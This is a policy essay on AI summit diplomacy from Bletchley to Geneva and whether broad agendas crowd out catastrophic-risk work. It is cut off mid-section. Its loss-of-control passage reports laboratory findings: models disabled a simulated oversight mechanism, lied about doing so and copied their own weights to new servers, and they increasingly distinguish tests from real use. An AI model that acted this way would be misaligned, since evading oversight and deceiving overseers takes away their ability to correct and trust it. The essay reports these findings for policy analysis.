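# Catastrophic AI risk and the broadening agenda of AI diplomacy

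## Where do governments discuss AI, and what is catastrophic AI risk?

AI diplomacy is the work governments do with one another on artificial intelligence, including summits, declarations, shared standards and joint testing. Its best-known part is a series of summits that began in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted governments and a handful of AI companies at Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi covered a growing list of subjects. Delegations from over 100 countries attended the New Delhi summit in February 2026. One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the other six dealt with subjects such as economic growth, science and access to computing power.

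Some people who worry about severe AI risks regard this widening of the agenda as a loss. They argue that diplomats have limited time, staff and political capital, and that a crowded agenda leaves less of each for preventing a disaster. Defenders of the wider agenda answer that most governments would stop attending meetings that covered only the hazards of systems built by a few companies in a few countries. Judging between these views requires some vocabulary and some knowledge of how the meetings work.

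### The risks in question

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, while older systems did one. Because models keep improving, a model that counts as frontier AI one year may not count the next. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of frontier developers small.

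Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale. Bengio and colleagues survey a broader set of "emerging risks", which also includes job losses and the effects of companion chatbots on their users. Most discussion of catastrophic risk focuses on two routes to catastrophe.

In the first, misuse, a person or group with a harmful aim uses AI to do something they could not have done otherwise. For example, someone with no laboratory training who wants to make a pathogen could ask a model to explain the steps and correct their mistakes. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. A novice might still fail, because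 they would also have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Trials comparing people who have AI help with people who have only the internet have produced mixed results. A recent one found that AI helped substantially on harmless stand-in tasks, while earlier ones found little or no benefit.

The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For example, an AI agent (a system that acts on a computer with little supervision) might copy itself to servers its operator cannot reach and keep running after the operator tries to shut it down. The system would have to be able to evade control and tend to do so, and people would have to deploy it with enough access to do damage. Researchers have seen parts of this behaviour in the laboratory. When they told models to achieve a goal "at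 all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new servers.

Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence on both routes to be incomplete. They find that AI systems can supply information relevant to biological weapons, but that the effect on real-world risk remains substantially uncertain. They also find that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. They warn that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Their sources date from before December 2025, so these judgements do not cover models released in 2026.

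Policymakers therefore face what the same source calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. This makes negotiation difficult, because a government that doubts the danger can always ask for more research first.

Frontier security means the measures that states and developers take to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Developers test models for dangerous capabilities and filter out questions about weapons, while governments can run their own tests or require companies to report incidents. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law. Official texts often use the word "safety" for these measures, but they also use it for much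 milder problems, such as unreliable answers, so a declaration that mentions safety may not be referring to catastrophic risk.

### The summit series

Governments have held four AI summits and named hosts for two more. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (BAKOM, 2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, gives the dates and theme for Geneva, and *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (Sharjah 24, 2026) reports the Emirati plan.

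| Date | Host | Official name | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Risks from frontier AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Innovation and practical use, with jobs and the environment |
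| 16–20 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | "People, Planet and Progress" |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates as co-chair (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | AI Summit | — |

Interoperability, a term that recurs in the later agendas, means arrangements that let different countries' AI rules, standards or tests work together without being identical. For example, if Japan and Canada accept each other's test results, a company can test a model once and sell it in both countries, even though their laws differ. The term can apply to ordinary trade, as in this example, or to frontier security, where two governments might agree on how to measure whether a model helps with weapons.

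Capacity-building means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI. It could involve training regulators in Nairobi, or giving researchers time on powerful computers that their universities cannot afford. The gap it addresses is large. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

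Inclusion can mean that more countries take part in decisions about AI, or that more people share in its benefits. A summit can invite a hundred delegations and achieve the first without doing much for the second. Some governments do not treat inclusion and safety as separate subjects. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for information technology, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 safety report that the two are closely tied for India and the Global South, and he named fair access to computing power and data among the things that matter.

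### Other places where governments discuss AI

Governments also discuss AI outside the summits. The United Nations has set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, which is open to all UN members and first met in Geneva in July 2026, as Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, produced the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, voluntary guidelines for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G20, which includes China, India, Brazil and other large economies, adopted a short set of AI principles in 2019 and has mostly treated AI as a matter of growth and development. Those principles drew on earlier ones from the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy market economies. The OECD also tracks national AI policies and supplied the 2026 safety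 report with four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. The network of AI safety institutes does more technical work, connecting government bodies that study and test advanced models so that they can compare methods and run tests together.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, described the summits as "the central venue for international collaboration on AI governance". That was before the UN's own Dialogue had met, and the description may not stay true. Still, the summits have brought heads of government and the chief executives of frontier AI companies to the same event, which helps explain why people argue so much over the agenda.

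### How a summit text comes about

Each summit so far has aimed to produce a written declaration, through the usual process of summit diplomacy. The host government writes a draft and sends it to the governments it has invited. Officials, usually from foreign and technology ministries, then negotiate the wording. They remove or soften phrases that an important state cannot accept, and may add a phrase that one state wants if the others have little objection. Most of this happens before the summit, where leaders or ministers endorse the finished text and have little room to rewrite it.

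Different people can endorse different texts at the same event. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration, while ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted a separate statement at their own meeting.

Unlike treaties, these declarations are not legally binding. Parliaments do not ratify them, courts cannot enforce them, and a government that ignores one risks at most its reputation. In Paris, 58 countries signed the final statement, including India, France and China, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the statement did not go far enough on global governance or on the effects of AI on national security.

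Governments negotiate over non-binding declarations partly because a declaration gives officials a reason to do follow-up work. The 2026 safety report exists because governments at Bletchley asked for such an assessment, and it still cites that mandate. A subject that is dropped from the declaration loses this kind of support, though work on it can continue elsewhere.

### Why the host has so much control

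A standing international organisation has members with formal rights, a secretariat that prepares the papers, and rules about who may put an item on the agenda. The AI summit series developed without these. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco and Trager, 2025), a policy memo from Oxford, describes the series so far as "an improvised sequence of summits" and lists hosting, the secretariat, the choice of participants, agenda setting and the frequency of meetings as the main elements that governments would have to design. ITU was more positive in the same year and saw a shift from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured, recurring process. Both descriptions fit, because the succession of hosts has become orderly, with Geneva and the Emirates lined up well in advance, but each host government still has full power to decide what its summit is about.

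Switzerland's preparations show how much that power covers. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council announced that it intended to host the 2027 summit and told two departments to start preparing with India, the preceding host (*Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). It had settled the financing by the time President Guy Parmelin made the formal announcement in New Delhi, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Swiss officials told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that they had picked the summit's name to suit ideals of inclusivity and neutrality. The government then set the theme and priorities and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to put them into practice. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives the expected cost as about CHF6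 million and adds that sponsors are to have no undue influence on the event.

A government that hosts a summit will want it to serve its own purposes. Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce that private investors had pledged nearly €110 billion for AI in France, and India ran an exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors alongside its talks. The first summit's narrow focus also came from its host. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had made AI a priority, and Britain chose safety as the subject. If hosts could not choose the subject, governments might never have held a summit on frontier risks, but later hosts are equally free to choose another subject.

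A host's influence is limited because it needs other governments to come and to sign, and it will try to avoid an embarrassing absence from the list of signatories, as happened in Paris. Hosts also share the work with the countries that host before or after them. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, India co-chaired Paris before holding its own, and the Emirates will co-chair Geneva the year before theirs, as Sharjah 24 reported. Switzerland has also opened a series of preparatory events to other governments, businesses and researchers. But the United States and China, where most frontier AI companies are based, have neither hosted nor co-chaired a summit, and neither is due to do so in 2027 or 2028. Like other governments, they influence the text mainly through the option of not signing it, although a refusal from either of them matters much more.

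## How could a broad agenda push out catastrophic risk?

The summit agenda grew from a single subject at Bletchley to five workstreams in Paris and seven working groups in New Delhi. Growth alone does not show that other subjects pushed safety out, because a longer agenda can come with more time and more staff. The critics are claiming displacement, meaning that work on one issue fell because other issues took the time, staff or political effort it needed. For that to have happened to catastrophic AI risk, four things must be true:

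1. Negotiating time and the attention of senior people are limited.
2. A specific commitment needs a minimum amount of both.
3. New topics on the agenda draw on the same supply.
4. When topics compete, the easier ones win.

If all four hold, frontier security loses ground as the agenda grows, even when nobody at the summit opposes it.

### Who makes the argument

Lucia Velasco came closest to stating the whole argument in *The AI Summit Series*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI before the Paris summit. Ministers and chief executives already have the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several UN meetings each year, so they have to choose which to attend. Once at a summit with a broad agenda, she argued, they will either neglect some topics or have their attention "spread shallowly across several workstreams". She also expected a broad agenda to hurt continuity, because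 hosts with less money would struggle to build on one another's work and promises on unrelated topics would become too numerous to track.

A specific commitment needs a minimum of negotiating time. Ministers can agree in minutes that AI should be safe, but a promise to test new models before release takes longer because someone has to settle what it means. In the Carnegie India podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and attended all four summits, said that promises like those companies made in Seoul leave open which tests to run, how much to involve outsiders, how openly to share the results, and which incidents to report to whom. Negotiators who run out of time before they reach these questions will probably fall back on general wording.

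Most critics of the New Delhi summit focused on competition between topics. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which organises discussions on international AI governance, told Transformer for its article *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* that he worried about "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". He said a good consultant would advise the hosts to push one thing, or maybe two. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the summit, said that safety and security now "vie for attention" with promises to speed up and spread AI. It predicted that this "overcrowding" would stop the main track from making tangible progress on governance. Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's lead organisers, rejected the criticism. He told Transformer that the agenda was "quite wide and comprehensive" and that the safety of frontier models remained on the table.

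Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a related argument after Paris in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. He warned India against combining extreme risk with faster AI development, diversity and present-day harms in one process, which would "at best result in watered down outputs" on all of them. He was partly concerned about time and focus, but he also expected confusion between separate issues and friction between the groups that care about each. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down AI Safety* similarly blamed stalled talks on people discussing AI safety in fundamentally different ways. Confusion and friction could weaken a text even at a summit with plenty of time.

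The argument is that easier topics win because they require less of governments. A host can announce a training programme or an investment fund without anyone else giving anything up. Agreement on frontier security would require the United States and China, or their companies, to accept outside checks on a technology they are racing to develop. Velasco, speaking to Transformer, asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country far from the frontier. In CEPA's *AI Summitry*, Anda Bologa expected the countries that bring concrete offers, such as computing power, training or finance, to shape future agendas. Safety offers less of this kind, since its main benefit is preventing a disaster.

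Critics on the other side made the same complaint about Bletchley. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society groups called it a missed opportunity, partly because it concentrated on speculative future risks over harms already happening. They too assumed that attention to one set of problems comes at the expense of another, but they disagreed about which problems deserve the time.

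Cuéllar disputes that assumption. He thinks the discussions of crop yields and public services in New Delhi did not dilute the safety agenda, because the rest of the world needs such discussions to take part in that agenda. He also cites ROOST, an effort announced in Paris to build open-source safety tools for companies that cannot afford to develop their own, as work that helps both with trust and with wider use of AI. Yet he thinks governments still take loss of control too lightly. Topics can share some work, as they do in ROOST, but ROOST does little to help negotiations over who may inspect a frontier model.

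### A worked example

To see how the premises fit together, suppose that ministers at a summit have 12 hours to negotiate, and that a specific commitment on any topic takes 4 hours.

| Illustrative arrangement | Hours per topic | Specific commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Three topics, equal time | 4 | 3 |
| Seven topics, equal time | About 1.7 | 0 |
| Seven topics, with 4 hours reserved for safety | 4 for safety, about 1.3 for each of the others | 1, on safety |
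| Seven working groups meeting in parallel | 12 | At least 7 |

Suppose each topic needs 4 hours of discussion and ministers have just enough time for three. If they spread that time across seven topics, they won't finish any of them. Reserving 4 hours for safety lets them finish that topic, and it doesn't stop them from finishing any other, because none of the others would have reached 4 hours anyway.

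Ministers do not have to divide their time equally. They could pick three of the seven topics, spend 4 hours on each and still leave with three commitments. Safety would suffer only if they did not pick it, so the difficulty of each topic matters. Suppose that safety still needs 4 hours but the other six topics need only 2 hours each. Ministers who want as many announcements as possible will leave safety out, even if none of them is hostile to it. They can get six commitments by spending all 12 hours on the easy topics. If they include safety, they have 8 hours left for four easy topics and finish with five commitments.

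The conclusion also depends heavily on the 4-hour minimum. If 1.7 hours were enough to produce something useful, such as an agreed definition, a broad agenda would slow progress on safety without stopping it, and a later summit could finish the work. But later hosts would have to continue what earlier ones started, and each host of the AI summits has been free to choose new priorities.

In the last row of the table, seven groups of officials each have 12 hours, which is three times what each group needs. Nothing is displaced, even though the agenda is as broad as before.

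The shortage of time can return if ministers must approve each text themselves. At 1 hour per text, seven texts take 7 of the ministers' 12 hours, so ministers can approve them all. At 2 hours per text, the seven would take 14 hours, and ministers would have to drop or weaken at least one. They would most likely choose a disputed text, since an undisputed one needs little discussion.

The argument therefore depends on whether a summit's bottleneck is the time of leaders and ministers, who handle topics one after another, or that of officials, who can divide the topics among themselves and work on them at the same time.

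### Which stages are serial?

Summits combine plenary and parallel sessions. Even Bletchley, with its narrow subject, split into smaller groups for part of its first day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2023) lists an opening plenary followed by separate discussions of frontier risks, including one on misuse. The parallel sessions also covered election disruption, loss of social trust and global inequality, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit’s day one agenda revealed* (2023).

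The New Delhi summit did more of its work in separate groups. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* explained that India chaired all seven working groups alongside international co-chairs. Brazil and Japan co-chaired the group on safe and trusted AI, which had its own official event in December 2025. CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) scheduled the event from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., with no other working group's subject on the programme.

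Working groups that meet separately may still rely on the same people. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai* (2026) lists working-group meetings for 10 January, with others in Hyderabad on 16 January and Bengaluru on 20 January. One official could have attended all three. If a single Indian team prepared the papers for all seven groups, their work was less parallel than the structure suggests. A small government with two officials who know about AI has to take the issues one after another, however many groups the host creates. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* notes that parallel workstreams can keep work on an issue going when the main summit turns to something else, but that they need a lot of money and coordination and can lose touch with one another.

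The working groups' output also came back together at the summit, where the inaugural session on the third day opened with conversations about their main results, according to Digital India's *India's vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026). The New Delhi event lasted five days, compared with two at Bletchley, so total meeting time had grown, but Chatham House described a single main day for technology executives and state representatives. A broad agenda could most plausibly push out catastrophic risk at this senior level, and among governments too small to staff seven groups.

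### What looks like displacement but has another cause

Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet*, written by people who attended, said the New Delhi summit "traded governance ambition for broad-based access". That description would be consistent with a broader agenda pushing out safety, but also with a government preferring access. Safety can get less attention at a summit for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

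One explanation is that governments have lost interest. If ministers no longer care much about catastrophic risk, clearing other topics from the agenda will not make them work on it. Abhishek Singh told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that in two years "the worst has not come true". Bologa saw governments in New Delhi treating AI less as a hazard and more as an economic asset to win. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) similarly described a move away from safety as the organising idea, towards adoption and development. The timing gives this explanation some support, since Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, noted that public interest was already declining by the Seoul summit, before the agenda had widened very far. Interest may have fallen first, and hosts may then have added topics because fewer governments wanted to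 spend two days on catastrophic risk. In that case the broad agenda would be a result of the decline in safety work and not its cause. Chatham House blamed overcrowding in one passage and waning political appetite for cooperation in another, and both explanations may be right.

A host or a powerful guest can also remove safety from the agenda on purpose. This takes almost no time, so it can happen on a short agenda as easily as on a long one. Much of what critics reported from Paris looks like deliberate removal. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Groups that wanted to present security threats and company safety plans had to organise sessions in hotels around the city. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that the organisers gave the international safety report a side event, and that Anne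 Bouverot, who ran the summit, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction". RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, added that the programme left no place for companies to follow up on their promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

The same programme included four days of preliminary scientific and cultural activities, so a lack of time overall does not explain these omissions well. Limited time on the main stage may also have contributed, since French companies and investment plans took up much of that time. These accounts come from critics who wanted the Paris summit to address risk, but they agree on the main facts.

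The United States also tried to remove subjects from the Paris text. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in *The Times* that Washington had insisted on leaving out existential risk, environmental impacts and the United Nations, and Torchio listed the same three objections. The final statement still had "Sustainable" in its title and aimed to align AI with the UN's sustainable development goals, and the United States refused to sign it. The French hosts kept the language on sustainability despite Washington's objections and could have tried to do the same for catastrophic risk, so American objections alone do not explain why the text had no substantial commitments on safety.

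Observers who watch only the summit may also mistake a topic's move to another forum for displacement. On the last afternoon in New Delhi, AI Safety Connect held a one-hour session on international coordination with speakers including ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). AI Safety Connect also meets around the UN General Assembly. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held a conference the following week, and government institutes continue to test models together. Ó hÉigeartaigh would welcome more of this, since he wants a dedicated process for security risks.

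If work on frontier security only moves to another forum, the total effort need not fall. The work may still lose something, because an hour at a side event does not give officials the mandate that a leaders' declaration does. Work can also move because it was displaced, when organisers find no room on the main agenda and go elsewhere. To tell whether anything was lost, a researcher would have to count what governments produced across all the forums and compare how senior the participants were.

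### Four predictions

The displacement argument can be tested, because it implies things that the other explanations do not.

If this explanation is right, summits should produce fewer specific safety commitments, ones that name who will do what and by when, as topics are added and all else stays the same. But summits have rarely differed only in their number of topics. Between Seoul and Paris, the host, the guest list and the American administration all changed. Bletchley and Seoul are easier to compare, because both had the same 28 participants and Britain helped to run both. Seoul had more themes, yet companies made more specific safety promises there than governments had made at Bletchley. That counts against the idea that every extra topic reduces safety commitments. It is compatible with a reduction that starts only above a certain number of topics, as in the example, where three topics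 still fit into the time available.

Counting summit commitments by title can overstate how much was done about catastrophic risk. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reported that the New Delhi summit produced two voluntary "Frontier AI Impact Commitments", and such a count would include these as safety output. But before the summit, Abhishek Singh had been asking frontier companies for data on how people use their models, so that governments could plan worker retraining. Such data may be useful without doing anything to prevent a catastrophe.

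The argument also implies that the same officials handle both safety and the newer topics. If one ministry handles frontier security and another handles computing power, a new working group on computing takes no staff time or attention from safety until its papers reach a minister. Staff lists, diaries and attendance records could show how often the same people do both. If the people who negotiated safety language in Seoul were drafting text on skills or computing two years later, and nobody had replaced them, that would be direct evidence of displacement. If governments had hired new people for the new topics, the argument could apply only to ministers and leaders.

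Narrow forums should produce more specific commitments than broad ones, but this is hard to test with the AI summits because they broadened both their topics and their membership. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* partly attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, to its clearly defined scope. It separately warns that admitting every country can make decisions harder and results weaker. A fair test would compare forums with similar members and different agendas. Otherwise, a small group's success might be credited to its short agenda when the actual reason was that it had fewer governments to satisfy.

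Finally, if a crowded agenda is the cause, reserving time for frontier security should lead to specific agreements again. This prediction is the most useful for telling the explanations apart. If ministers set aside 4 hours for the subject and agree on something specific, they had probably lacked time. If they produce another general statement, lack of interest or opposition from a powerful state is more likely. The six-hour event in December 2025 was only a partial test, because it reserved time for a working group and covered safe and trusted AI in general. The ministers' agenda stayed crowded, and Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that the final declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate the technology. Velasco's proposal for a separate track on advanced AI would reserve time at the ministers' level. Geneva will be the next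 opportunity to try it.

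## Is diplomatic attention scarce, and does one issue take it from another?

The displacement argument rests on the premise that ministers and officials have limited attention. Political scientists have studied that limit for decades, first in national governments and later in international bodies. Their work gives good support to the claim that leaders can deal with only a few subjects at a time, but weaker support to the claim that a new subject must take time from an old one.

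### Theories of political attention

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued that people cannot weigh every option and fact before they decide, so they look at a few options and settle for one that is good enough. In a 1971 essay, he wrote that information uses up attention. The more reports an official receives, the less attention each can get, so sending another may not help. Simon also pointed out that one person has to take difficult matters more or less in turn, while an organisation can work on many at once by giving them to different departments.

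Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, two American political scientists, built a theory of government on this idea. Specialists in committees and ministry divisions handle hundreds of subjects in parallel. Presidents, cabinets and full parliaments take up the few subjects that the specialists cannot settle or that have suddenly become urgent. Policy on a subject tends to change slowly while it stays with the specialists, but once it reaches the top, leaders can change a great deal in a short time before they move on to something else.

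Jones and Baumgartner called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in palaeontology that species hardly change for long periods and then evolve rapidly. Governments ignore early signs of a problem because they are busy with other things and because rules such as unanimity make any change difficult. When the signs become too strong to ignore, they often overreact.

Under punctuated equilibrium, year-to-year changes in government attention should include more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones than a bell curve allows. The changes would roughly follow a bell curve if governments adjusted their attention in proportion to the news they received. Researchers have found the predicted pattern in many countries. It is most pronounced in budgets and legislation, where change is hardest, and milder in parliamentary questions and hearings.

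The theory also suggests why governments' interest in catastrophic AI risk may have faded after the first summit. Bletchley came a year after the release of ChatGPT and a few months after prominent researchers had warned of extinction, so it may have been one of those sudden peaks of attention. Attention usually falls after a peak, whether or not anyone adds new subjects to the agenda. By the same reasoning, a quiet period can end abruptly, as may yet happen after the AI incidents of 2026.

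### Leaders' agendas in Europe

The European Council, where EU heads of government meet, resembles the AI summits in some ways. Its members meet in private, decide by consensus and publish conclusions. Until the end of 2009, the chair also passed to a new country every six months, and many chairs used the position to promote their own priorities.

Researchers sorted about 40,000 statements from the European Council's conclusions between 1975 and 2010 into 21 subjects. Foreign affairs, the economy and the running of the EU made up about half of the text. Their combined share ranged from 27% to 77%, depending on the year. When it was high, the other 18 subjects shared what was left, and most of them were missing from the conclusions for at least a year on several occasions. The changes followed the pattern that punctuated equilibrium theory predicts, except that moderate cuts in a subject's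 share were more common than in other institutions. In the most extreme case, a subject's share grew about thirtyfold from one year to the next.

The method accounts for some of this apparent displacement. The researchers measured each subject as a share of the text, so a gain for one subject always appears as a loss for others. But the leaders could write longer conclusions, and in years when they did, they usually covered a wider range of subjects. Their agenda also became more varied over the whole period. The trend on a standard diversity index rose from below 2 to above 2.5. The index would reach about 3.0 if all 21 subjects had equal shares.

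A subject could also leave the European Council's agenda because leaders had settled the main question and passed the details to ministers or the European Commission, in which case work on it might even increase. The AI summits have no similar permanent body to take over the work. Some of it continues at the safety institutes and through the international safety report, but nobody has a general duty to continue work on the issues a summit drops. Being dropped from a summit declaration is therefore probably worse for an AI issue than being dropped from the European Council's conclusions is for an EU issue.

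The claim that easier topics win did not hold in 1987, when European leaders were arguing over the budget, regional funds and farm spending. They agreed on only one set of conclusions all year, and foreign affairs, normally their largest subject, took up less than 1% of the text. The hardest subject displaced easier ones because the EU needed a budget and the leaders could not leave the dispute to someone else. Governments face no comparable deadline for agreeing on frontier security. The tendency to choose easy topics may therefore apply mainly to forums whose members can leave the hard ones unsettled.

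### The work below ministers

Most negotiation in the EU happens at a lower level, in working parties of national officials who prepare decisions for the Council, where ministers from the member states meet. *Political attention in the Council of the European Union* (Häge 2016) records the dates and lengths of more than 70,000 working-party meetings between 1995 and 2014. Foreign affairs accounted for 35% of the meetings, justice and home affairs for 12%, and energy for 1%.

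Working parties settle most questions themselves, and ministers usually approve the result without debate. The EU can create a new working party by a simple majority vote of its members' ambassadors, so it can respond to a new subject by adding specialists without taking any away from existing subjects. The number and length of ministers' meetings, however, hardly changed over the twenty years. As in the example of ministers with 12 hours, lower-level work can proceed in parallel, but ministers' time is fixed.

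Even the work done in parallel is limited by the supply of meeting rooms and interpreters. Häge describes how one official from the country holding the presidency decides between working-party chairs who want the same ones. The system also takes many people to run. Over the period, the EU used 437 working parties and sub-groups, which met about 3,600 times a year, and governments often sent specialists from their capitals to attend. The seven working groups for New Delhi were a small effort by comparison, and most of the governments invited to the summit could not staff a system like the EU's for AI alone.

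### How issues reach the Security Council

Members of the UN Security Council have few chances to raise new issues and plenary time is scarce, according to Columbia SIPA's *Bargaining in the UN Security Council*, even though the Council can meet at any time and is supposed to respond quickly to wars. *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) measures how long 276 episodes of civil conflict took to reach the agenda. The Council discussed Libya six days after the 2011 uprising became an armed conflict. It took more than ten years to discuss Uganda and about twenty to discuss the war between north and south Sudan, and it never discussed many other conflicts.

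A shortage of time cannot explain differences as large as these. Binder and Golub found that the interests of the five permanent members strongly affected the speed, although those members cannot veto agenda decisions, which need any nine of the fifteen votes. The interests of the ten elected members also mattered, sometimes more than those of the permanent five. A conflict's severity had an effect too, but apparently a smaller one than members' interests and disagreements. *Selective attention*, which covers the Council's discussions of armed conflicts from 1989 to 2019, likewise found that deadlier conflicts were more likely to get attention. It also found, contrary to the usual view, that conflicts were more likely to reach the agenda when members had divergent interests in them.

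The Security Council's experience suggests that governments sometimes put a subject on the agenda because they disagree about it. Disagreement alone therefore may not keep the United States and China from discussing frontier AI security. But discussing a conflict is much easier than agreeing on what to do, and a permanent member can still veto any resolution that follows.

Items also stay on the Council's agenda longer than on those of the AI summits. Once members have put a conflict on the Council's agenda, it is difficult to remove, and many UN members objected when the Council tried to make removal easier. The host of an AI summit sets the agenda almost from scratch, so a subject can drop off without anyone proposing its removal. Catastrophic risk is therefore more likely to lose its place when the host changes than a war is when the Council's presidency changes.

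### Commitments at the G7 and G20

Researchers at the University of Toronto count the commitments in G7 and G20 declarations. *G7 France*, a publication for the G7 summit in Évian, gives the figures for development aid and related subjects. G7 leaders made no development commitments in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. This is consistent with an emergency displacing other issues, although the pandemic also disrupted the summit itself. Leaders made 14 development commitments in 2022, 29 in 2023 and 44 in 2024, but only 13 in 2025.

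Development commitments fell in 2025, but they made up 9% of all commitments in both 2024 and 2025, which implies that the total fell from roughly 490 to roughly 145. Leaders promised less on development because they promised less on almost everything, so another subject need not have displaced it. Anyone who counts safety commitments at the AI summits also has to compare them with the total.

The G20's 2025 Johannesburg declaration grew during drafting without becoming more demanding. The final text contained 195 commitments, compared with an average of 171 across all G20 summits, according to the G20 Research Group. The second draft had contained 136. Most of the final commitments were weak and largely promised to continue what governments were already doing. Negotiators evidently had room for more promises. If anything was scarce, it was the time or the willingness to make them specific,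 and the count doesn't establish which.

Members also kept their G7 development promises about as often as their other promises, at 77% compared with 78% for all subjects. Those figures cover only 62 selected priority commitments made between 1996 and 2024. They show no sign of unusually poor follow-up on a subject with a modest share of the agenda. G20 governments have nonetheless started to worry about the number of subjects they cover. At their 2024 summit in Rio, they ordered a review of the forum's work since 2008. The G20 Research Group has begun comparing its compliance data with the review's findings, including those on streamlining the G20's workstreams.

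### Governments with few negotiators

Attention is scarcer for governments with small delegations. Climate and trade conferences often split into groups that negotiate at the same time, and a delegation of three people can sit in on at most three at once. A large delegation can follow every group and bring its own lawyers and scientists. Small countries partly make up for this by working together. In climate talks, members of the Alliance of Small Island States coordinate their positions and share the negotiating. Delegation size is therefore an imperfect guide to influence, which also depends on a country's economic weight and on how much others need its agreement.

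Diplomats' requests reflect a shortage of attention in AI diplomacy. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting in New York where ambassadors, UN officials and outside experts discussed the UN's new Dialogue on AI governance. Participants wanted predictable timetables, and hybrid meetings so that officials could take part from their capitals. They also warned against duplicating existing forums and asked for help building countries' diplomatic capacity. These requests make sense for governments that cannot send a specialist to every meeting.

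Participants at the same meeting agreed that the Dialogue's agenda had to be "selective and phased", but then identified five priority areas, ranging from safety and development to technical standards and the concentration of power. Diplomats can agree that an agenda is too long and still find it hard to choose what to leave out.

More than 40 countries had taken part in early consultations on the Dialogue, about a fifth of the UN's membership. The others may have lacked staff or interest, or may have been waiting for a later stage. A count of the officials who work on AI in each foreign ministry and each mission in Geneva would be more informative than the number of participants, especially if the count also recorded their other duties. An extra working group is a much heavier burden for a government with one AI official than for the United States or China. A broad agenda could therefore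 exhaust many small delegations without reducing the time the most important governments have for frontier security.

### Does concern about one risk reduce concern about another?

Even if attention is limited, two issues need not compete, because news about one AI danger might make people take others more seriously. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public with three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

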